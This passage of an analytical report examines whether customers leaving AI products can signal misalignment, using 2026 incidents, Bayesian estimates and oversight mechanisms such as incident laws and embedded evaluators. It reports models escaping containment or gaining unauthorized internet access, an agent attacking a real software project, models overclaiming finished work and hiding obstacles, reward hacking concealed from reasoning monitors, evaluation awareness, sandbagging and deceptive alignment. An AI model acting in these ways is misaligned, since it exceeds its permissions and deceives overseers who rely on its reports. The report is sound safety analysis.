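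OpenAI responded more drastically to other incidents in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

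Beaumont (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that OpenAI was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization.

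Customers couldn't have warned OpenAI of these problems. ChatGPT and the API kept running during the September pause, and customers couldn't stop using a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The company had already acted on each incident by the time the public learned of it.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity. This suggests that demand was strong, although some customers could still have left over the news. The article also mentions public warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. People who knew more about the systems may have been quicker to leave than paying customers.

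### What growth can hide

Anthropic and AISI disclosed most of the Claude incidents in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company grew very fast even if the incidents drove customers away.

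But quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The percentages imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the three quarters, so revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and then by about $5.4 billion. The $1.4 billion difference is weak evidence of a reaction to the incidents, because growth of 144 percent in a quarter was unlikely to last, and prices, competition or a shortage of computing power could each account for a difference of that size.

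Like the adoption figures, the revenue total could hide departures. If customers who accounted for a tenth of second-quarter revenue, about $1.2 billion, had left in disgust, Anthropic would still have reported $17 billion as long as new customers and heavier use by the remaining ones added about $6.6 billion.

### Who found which failures

In this small set of cases, users found most of the visible failures in released products, and testers found the subtle one in GPT-6.2. But OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update before the public did, while data from ordinary users wrongly suggested that it was fine. Users then noticed the extreme flattery, but it took controlled experiments to show how strongly milder flattery affects people. Lemkin, a user, caught a false statement that a more trusting customer might have believed.

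The attack by Mythos 5 wasn't subtle, and a maintainer recognized the malicious code without any special test. AISI discovered that the model was responsible because it was running on AISI's machines. Who finds a failure may therefore depend more on who has access to the model than on how subtle the failure is. Users find failures in the products they use, and testers find them in unreleased models and unusual configurations, where there are no customers to complain. Testers also miss failures, and Anthropic missed the January 2026 incident for about seven months.

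None of the public failures led to a visible, lasting loss of customers, partly because developers usually repaired the product within days or weeks, before most customers had to decide whether to stay. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how customers would react if a developer refused to fix an obvious fault.

| Case | Who noticed, and how | What the developer did | Did customers leave? |
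|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers had doubts; users then complained in public | Restored the previous version within days | No visible loss; weekly users kept growing |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Users, who saw them on X | Deleted posts, changed the code and apologized | One US agency dropped a planned deal, then signed one |
| Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | The customer, who found his data gone | Offered a refund and separated test from live databases | The customer stayed; revenue grew |
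| Grok's sexualized images, early 2026 | X users, the people pictured, campaigners and governments | Restricted image editing | Three countries blocked Grok, then restored access; the Pentagon went ahead |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI's security monitoring; outsiders spotted the malicious code | Investigated and changed its practices | No customers used this configuration; Anthropic's revenue grew |
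| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | OpenAI's own monitoring | Paused training and evaluation until October 1 | The model had no customers |
| GPT-6.2's unmentioned obstacles, November 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Released the models and added instructions to Codex | Too recent to tell |

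## Can market abandonment be relied on as a safety signal for capable systems?

Most customers stayed with OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic after their models misbehaved. If customers reliably left misaligned systems, their staying would be reassuring. Both market abandonment (many customers leaving a product) and its absence would then be safety signals, meaning observations that should change our estimate of whether a system is safe.

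The argument for relying on customers in this way has five premises:

1. Misaligned conduct harms the customer.
2. The customer notices the harm and attributes it to the system.
3. The customer can leave.
4. Other customers learn from the departure.
5. The developer responds by removing the fault.

These premises are fairly plausible for faults that customers can see and suffer from, but much less plausible for a capable system that conceals its goals.

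### The case for relying on customers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the standard economic case for expecting companies to build safe products. If customers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse to buy a dangerous product or will pay less for it. A company that sells one anyway damages its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a reason to spend money on safety now.

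Askell and her coauthors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this. Employees and investors also care about what their products do to people, so actual incentives should be somewhat stronger than in the model.

The case seems stronger for AI agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that invents a fact may waste a few minutes, but an agent that can make payments or change records may do damage before anyone reads its output. Companies should therefore pay more for an agent they can trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control, argues that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

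The essay adds that organizations try systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make any consequential decision.

Even a critic of AI companies expects commercial pressure to fix much of their models' misbehavior. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. These habits annoy paying customers and slow the developer's own research, so the developer has two reasons to fix them. The essay gave a roughly 70 percent chance that within a year the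 problem would be much smaller, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models.

The Knight essay's best real example of market discipline is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. The essay argues that safety helped cause these outcomes.

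According to the essay, Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, which was a regulator's decision, so the example doesn't show that customers caused it to fall behind. Car crashes are also unusually easy to notice and attribute. The essay contrasts them with the harms of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Researchers still disagree about what those harms are, and market forces have arguably failed to make companies careful. According to the essay, some uses of AI will probably resemble transport and others will resemble social media.

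### Harm to people who aren't customers

Customers have little reason to abandon a product if it harms other people instead of them. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that helps judges decide whom to detain before trial. A biased program harms defendants, but the customer is a court system. They compare this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered the buyers as well as pedestrians and other drivers.

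A customer may gain from an AI system's misconduct, whereas a driver with bad brakes is in danger herself. Suppose a company uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers, and the agent gets lower prices by lying about rival offers. The company never told it to lie and might be appalled to find out, but it sees only a lower bill. Similarly, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the AI Security Institute's test, it was pursuing the task it had been given. A customer who had set that task might have been pleased with the result.

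Liability can correct this by making the developer or the customer pay for harm to others. If the suppliers in the example could discover the lies and sue, the company would have a reason to stop using the agent. But Askell and colleagues point out that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and that others may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover.

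The limit on what a company can pay matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion sells a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. Even if every victim could sue and win, the developer would have far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

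Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing gives a sense of how much attention the risks to investors and the risks to the public each get. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

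A share prospectus is supposed to be about risks to investors, so its emphasis on them isn't evidence of indifference to other people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Directors therefore have a duty to consider outsiders, even though outsiders have no business with the company that they could withdraw.

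### Noticing the fault and having somewhere to go

AI output is often a credence good, meaning that customers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Askell and colleagues expect the safety of a complex model to be just as hard for customers to judge, much as passengers can't evaluate aviation software. An overconfident developer may also release a risky system in good faith, without warning anyone.

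The faults described in the Redwood essay are detectable but not obvious. When its author asked Claude whether it had completed all its instructions, a question any customer could have asked, Claude usually admitted at once that it hadn't. But the failures were most common on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and many customers use AI mainly for easier work. The author also found that separate AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating.

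One heavy user of two models had the impression that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. He says that his way of using them probably makes such faults more common. If he is right about the trend, though, customers could become more satisfied while the gap between apparent and real quality grew.

A customer who notices a fault may face high switching costs and may have no better product to switch to. When several developers race to release similar systems, each can get ahead by cutting back on safety work, which pressures the others to do the same. Askell and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". If all the main products share a fault as a result, a customer can escape it only by giving up that kind of AI, and switching developers does not punish any of them for the fault.

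Askell and colleagues don't claim that such a race is inevitable, since it depends on a real advantage to being first, and companies that enter a market later often do better. They also note that drug companies value speed but don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure together make unsafe products expensive. This example supports the idea that incentives work, but it is an argument for combining all three, not for relying on market pressure alone.

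### What other companies learn from a departure

A single customer's departure rarely matters much to a large developer, but it matters more if others follow. Greve (2011), in *Fast and Expensive*, studied this using data on a disappointing innovation in ferry shipping. Companies imitated others' decisions to adopt the innovation, but avoided it once those others had started using it or had abandoned it.

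This supports the argument because it means that bad experiences can spread, and that a product may lose prospective customers even before existing ones quit. It also shows why early growth is poor evidence of quality. One company may copy another's decision to adopt a product before either knows how well it works.

Two other works suggest that a product can gain or lose customers for reasons that have little to do with how it performs. Greve and Seidel (2015), in *The Thin Red Line Between Success and Failure*, argue that an innovation's success depends on early chance events as well as its quality. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argues that some processes may spread inefficient innovations while others spread efficient ones.

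Ferry companies can probably learn from each other more easily than most organizations can. A ferry company can compare a ship's earnings with its costs, and its rivals can see whether the ship is still in service. But an insurer's rivals can't see which language model it uses to review claims. If the insurer replaces a model because it was rejecting valid claims, its rivals may never find out.

Greve's findings don't settle whether confidential contracts could stop this kind of learning altogether. A contract that keeps prices and performance data secret would block some of the most useful information, and a confidential settlement could hide an entire dispute. But the insurer's own interest in keeping quiet is probably a bigger obstacle than any contract, because announcing why it left would tell thousands of customers that their claims might have been wrongly rejected.

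Some information will still get out, because employees change jobs, consultants advise several clients in the same industry, and public agencies may have to release records. But this information is often incomplete. A rival that hears only that the insurer "moved to another model" can't tell whether the old one was dishonest, slow or expensive.

### Repairs that remove only the visible signs

If customers do leave, the developer will want to remove whatever drove them away, which may be the fault itself or only the signs by which customers recognized it. An accidental experiment at Google shows how one can exist without the other.

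Many models write out their reasoning before answering. During training, they sometimes learn "reward hacking", which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. The shortcut often appears in the model's written reasoning, which makes it easier to catch.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

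| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown during training, although anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that it had shrunk by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

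In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that the pressure caused the 26 percent rise, since models may learn more shortcuts during training anyway. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

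This experiment involved no customers. The penalty was part of the training process, where it could shape the model directly, whereas a lost contract affects a model only through how the developer responds. A developer that investigates why customers left and corrects the cause needn't repeat Google's mistake. The risk is greater if it trains the next model to draw fewer complaints, because a model can do that by behaving better or by making bad behavior harder to notice. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update was closer to this kind of pressure, and it made the model more flattering.

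*Moloch's Bargain* studies a setting more like a market, in which language models compete for audiences. It reports that training models to win over an audience made them more likely to spread disinformation, and in one test increased their promotion of harmful behavior by 16.3 percent. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Training for the audience's approval was part of the cause, so more competition for it wouldn't have helped.

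Developers fix many faults, and they quickly repaired most of the failures described in the previous section. The Redwood essay predicts reasonably fast progress on the kinds of misalignment that are easy to notice and measure. It is more skeptical about the rest, because a developer can satisfy most customers by improving performance on work that is easy to check.

Some repairs would also require a developer to slow down while its rivals don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If so, a fault that takes a year to fix might stay in the product even though the developer wanted to remove it.

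### Systems that behave well while watched

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes good test results harder to interpret because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. The AI Security Institute couldn't rule this out when newer Claude models attacked less often in its follow-up tests. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

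If a model behaves well in tests but badly in ordinary use, customers will encounter the conduct that testers missed. This is one of the better arguments for paying attention to customers, but it works only if the model's good behavior stops when the testing does.

A more capable system could have reason to behave well in ordinary use too. Cano (2026) explains why in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*. If training has given a system a goal that its developers didn't intend and would penalize if they discovered it, the system can best pursue that goal by hiding it and doing what they want. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It requires only that the system choose actions according to how well they serve its goal, not that it have feelings or resent its developers.

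If such a system kept a company's accounts, it would make no suspicious entries, because any one of them could lead the company to replace it. It might behave differently if it ever gained enough control that nobody could replace it, but until then the accounts would be accurate. The company would be unharmed and would have nothing to notice, no reason to leave and no warning to pass on to others. The developer would receive no complaint to act on. Concealment therefore makes all five premises fail, so adding more customers, or more attentive ones, might not help.

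Commercial pressure could make concealment more likely. The Redwood essay points out that developers choose among training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. This favors models that cheat in training but show no sign of it afterwards as much as it favors honest models. These include "schemers", which behave well for now in order to gain power later. If schemers avoid getting caught, observers can't distinguish a world full of them from one in which alignment turned out to be easy.

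There is little sign that customers are in this position today. The Redwood essay attributes the faults of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to habits that training rewarded by mistake, rather than to coherent hidden goals or intentional sabotage. It also argues that we could rule out successful scheming if we were confident that models weren't capable enough to sustain it undetected. That reassurance weakens as models improve.

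The Knight essay accepts that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but regards this as an engineering problem that developers can address. They can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and limit the damage any one system can do. These efforts may well succeed. But developers, testers and security staff do this work, so its success would be a reason to trust testing and safeguards, and wouldn't make customers' loyalty a better indicator of whether a system is safe.

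### Many chances for a slip

The best reply to the worry about concealment is that concealment would have to work nearly every time. A system with millions of users performs an enormous number of tasks, and some users are careful, suspicious or trying to expose it. Even a system that is very good at deception should eventually make a mistake.

If each task carries an independent chance *s* of a slip, the chance of at least one slip in *n* tasks is

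P(at least one slip) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Suppose the system slips only once in ten million tasks but performs a billion tasks a year. It will slip about 100 times a year. If people recognize one slip in 50, they will recognize about two a year, with an 86 percent chance of recognizing at least one.

This is a good argument that deployment can reveal hidden misalignment, but a weaker argument that market abandonment will reveal it. Two strange incidents among a billion tasks might persuade the developer to investigate, but would persuade few customers to leave. Most customers would never hear of the incidents, and those who did might reasonably attribute them to ordinary error.

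The calculation also assumes that each task gives the system a new chance to misbehave. This is reasonable for a system with a constant tendency to misbehave, but less reasonable for one that would do so only in particular circumstances, such as when it could switch off the software that monitors it. If those circumstances never arise in bookkeeping, ten billion bookkeeping tasks provide no more evidence of how the system would behave in them than ten tasks would.

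Developers also replace their models too often for any one to build a long record. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) already compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI announced the GPT-6.2 models in November. An earlier model's good record is some evidence about its successor if the developer trained them similarly, but the successor may be better at avoiding slips.

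### How much a lack of departures should reassure us

How much we learn from customers staying depends on how likely they would be to stay if the system were misaligned. Let *M* stand for a misaligned system, *A* for an aligned one, and *C* for calm, meaning a year without an exodus of customers. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives

P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*) P(*C* | *M*) / [P(*M*) P(*C* | *M*) + P(*A*) P(*C* | *A*)]

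Suppose, using invented figures, that we initially think a system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If it is aligned, the chance that customers don't abandon it is 95 percent rather than 100, since they sometimes leave good products too.

If customers could see misalignment, they would probably leave, so suppose the chance of a calm year is only 30 percent. A calm year would then be useful reassurance, because it would lower the estimated chance of misalignment from 10 percent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855), or about 3 percent. If misalignment were hidden, customers would be as likely to stay as with an aligned system. The chance of a calm year would be 95 percent either way, and the estimate would remain at 10 percent.

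| If the system is misaligned, the fault would be | Chance of calm if misaligned | Estimate after a calm year | Estimate after an exodus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 30% | about 3% | about 61% |
| Hidden | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be visible or hidden | 62.5% | about 7% | about 45% |

The last row is the most realistic, because we usually don't know which kind of misalignment to expect. A calm year lowers the estimated probability of misalignment from 10 percent to about 7, but the whole drop comes from visible misalignment, which falls from 5 percent to 1.6. The probability of hidden misalignment rises slightly, from 5 percent to 5.2, because a calm year makes visible misalignment less likely.

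More years without an exodus don't solve this. If each year is independent, ten of them would almost eliminate the possibility of visible misalignment, but the overall estimate of misalignment would never fall below about 5.3 percent. After the first few years, customers' continued loyalty would add almost nothing to what we knew, so a decade without an exodus would be far less than ten times as reassuring as a single year.

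People may agree about how often customers abandon AI systems but disagree about how reassuring that is. Someone who expects misaligned systems to be clumsy should be quite reassured when few customers leave, while someone who expects them to be strategic should learn nothing from it. Market data can't settle this disagreement, since both expect to see the same thing.

### Customers who leave for other reasons

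In this example, customers leaving is much stronger evidence of misalignment than customers staying is of alignment, as long as customers rarely leave aligned systems. In practice, they have many reasons to leave one. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark index and cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. Google was still offering the model only to selected users, but a price gap of that size could easily draw customers away from a rival model that had not misbehaved.

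The gap also depended on a temporary 50 percent discount. At its standard price of $3.98, Gemini would cost about 1.2 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Customers who cared only about price might switch to Google during the discount and switch back afterward. Anyone who read departures as a safety signal would worry first about OpenAI's model and later about Google's, though neither model had changed.

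Price changes can make a customer exodus much weaker evidence of misalignment. Suppose a price war raises the chance of an exodus from 5 to 30 percent for an aligned system, and from 70 to 78 percent for a visibly misaligned one. An exodus would then raise the estimated probability of misalignment from 10 percent to about 22 percent, instead of 61 percent, so most exoduses would be false alarms.

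Asking customers why they left would help, but their reasons can be hard to separate. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 to several things, including users' dislike of some recent Claude models, the data retention terms for its Fable model, and competition from the impressive GPT-6 Astra. Data terms and a better rival have nothing to do with misalignment, but dislike of a model is more ambiguous. A customer who found Claude "lazy" may have seen it claim that unfinished work was complete, which the Redwood essay considers misalignment, or may simply have wanted a more capable model.

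False alarms also make real ones easier to miss. If most departures turn out to be about price, a developer's managers will reasonably assume that the next one is too. They may cut the price, win the customers back and never look for a fault.

### Harm that comes before anyone can leave

Even a reliable signal can come too late. A company has to suffer some harm, recognize it, decide to leave and find a replacement before others can take its departure as a warning. Suppose a system's bad decisions cost a company $10,000 a day, and the company takes 60 days to notice and another 30 to switch. It will lose $900,000. It may survive that, and the next company can learn from its experience.

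Relying on market abandonment works for harms that are limited and reversible. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures after release could expose customers and the public to catastrophic or irreversible harm. They expect such failures to become more likely as systems become more capable, because people will rely on them in more areas and for more critical tasks. Some failures may also happen too fast for anyone to respond, like the sudden market crashes that automated trading can cause.

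The Knight essay is generally optimistic about market forces but makes an exception for a developer that becomes very large. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single episode of misbehavior could destroy an enormous amount of data. Customers might then abandon the company, and it might go out of business, but the data would still be lost.

Askell and colleagues think market forces and liability would do even less if AI progress came in sudden leaps. A developer years ahead of its rivals could gain more from using its system, for instance to undermine competitors or seize resources, than from selling access, so it would have little reason to care whether customers stayed. They suggest that safeguards applied before release, such as industry rules or international oversight, might then work better than penalties applied afterwards.

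A system can also do harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's research model might have done when it gained internet access.

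## What would make withdrawals more informative?

A withdrawal reveals misbehavior only if somebody noticed a failure, traced it to the system and reported it to a person who acted on it. Organizations can improve each of these steps, but they gain little from improving one that already works fairly well. If reviewers notice one failure in 1,000 and managers act on half of the reports, acting on all of them would only double a small number of withdrawals. Noticing one failure in ten would multiply that number by 100.

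### Planting errors to find out what reviewers miss

An organization can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some deliberately. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s, and airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. The experiment in which doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients used the same idea.

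Suppose a hospital plants *S* errors in a batch of AI-written notes. Reviewers catch *s* of the planted errors and *n* real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, reviewers should catch about the same share of each, so

estimated number of real errors = *nS*/*s*

If the reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors and 6 real ones, the batch contained about 6 × 50/10 = 30 real errors, of which they missed about 24. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent, which would mean between 18 and 54 real errors. Chance variation in how many real errors they caught would widen that range further.

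The bigger risk is that the planted errors are too easy. People tend to plant mistakes they can easily imagine, such as a wrong drug name, and real mistakes may be subtler. If reviewers catch half the planted errors but only a tenth of the real ones, and they find 6 real errors, they will estimate a total of 12 when the true number is about 60. Planting copies of errors that earlier audits found would help, though these may still be easier to find than the errors those audits missed.

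The method works much less well on a system that reacts to being tested. If the system recognizes the exercise (evaluation awareness, discussed earlier), it may make fewer real errors until the exercise ends, in which case the estimate won't apply to the rest of the year. If the system hides its misconduct, that misconduct will also be harder to spot than the errors the hospital planted. If another AI model does the reviewing, it may recognize the planted errors as a test and flag them while letting real ones through.

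Planting errors takes reviewers' time, and somebody has to remove every one before a false dose reaches a patient. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also start flagging correct notes. The hospital should count these false alarms too, because doctors will stop reading the flags if most of them are wrong.

### Comparing results with and without the system

People who notice a bad outcome may blame the user, the data or chance. A randomly chosen comparison group that works without the system can help rule out these explanations. For example, a welfare agency could randomly select some applications for caseworkers to assess without seeing the program's risk score, then compare how often appeals overturn decisions made with and without it. Because the applications are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the program. METR's experiments with programmers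 used the same design.

This establishes how much harm the system causes overall, but not which cases it harmed. It can also require many cases. In the earlier example of flawed AI advice, detecting the harm took about 15,000 patients in each group. A hospital with 500 such patients a year would need 60 years to fill both groups. If 100 hospitals of that size pooled their results, they would need about seven months.

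Hospitals might want a smaller comparison group, so that fewer patients go without a system that may help them. But if only one patient in ten went without it, the study would need about 83,000 patients in total instead of 30,000. The groups can also influence each other, since doctors may apply what they learn from the system to patients in the comparison group.

Withholding the system from a comparison group of employees is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Those employees also stay in practice at working without the system, which makes withdrawing it easier later.

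### Recalls of AI medical devices

Even if an organization knows that a system failed, other organizations may never hear about it. Medical devices are one of the few markets with a public record of withdrawals. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3 percent).

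| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

Errors in the device's output caused most of the recalls, so this record captures the kind of failure that customers often miss. But some of these recalls were probably repairs, since FDA rules allow a company to recall a device by correcting it and leaving it in use.

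About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of this could be because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. The study's survival estimates account for this and still show first recalls becoming less common over time. About 3.4 percent of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1 percent over the next two years, and 1.7 percent over the two years after that.

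Devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. However, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found weaker evidence for this link. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the study, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

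Recall counts depend on detection as well as on faults. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that their devices are used in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

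The data also omit software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and companies may fix many AI faults through such updates. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

### Incident-reporting laws

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. The two state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

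| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay | Duty applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and policing | At most 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Rules for high-risk systems postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or later |
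| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, by a similar threshold | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

These laws cover only a small share of the failures in this report. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The omissions OpenAI found in GPT-6.2, which failed to mention a missing file, would fall far short of this standard.

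The reports also don't go directly to customers. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish anonymized annual summaries. This makes companies more willing to be candid, but it also prevents a customer of one developer from learning from another developer's incident in time to act on it.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would do more to help customers learn from each other, because a provider that withdraws or recalls a system for breaking the rules must tell its deployers. A similar US rule might have led PredPol's provider to warn police departments still using the product, but only if the provider had accepted that the product was at fault.

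Developers can only report incidents they discover, so companies that monitor their models closely will file more reports and may appear less safe than companies that barely monitor theirs. Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in more of the subtle failures, but regulators would then have to find the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

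Independent assessors can look for failures that a developer has missed or would prefer not to report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these assessors need to work inside the company, because tests on a finished model come too late to catch harm during development. Testing only the model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does.

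Anthropic announced such an arrangement on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees work in its offices with internal tools and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information belongs in those categories.

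These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check most of the basis for that judgment.

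An earlier METR review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had less access but was more open. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions, though it could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Assessors who see more confidential information will probably have to leave more out of their reports, so deeper access can make their conclusions better informed but harder for others to verify.

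OpenAI announced its own program in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of the details below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
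| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, without payment; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

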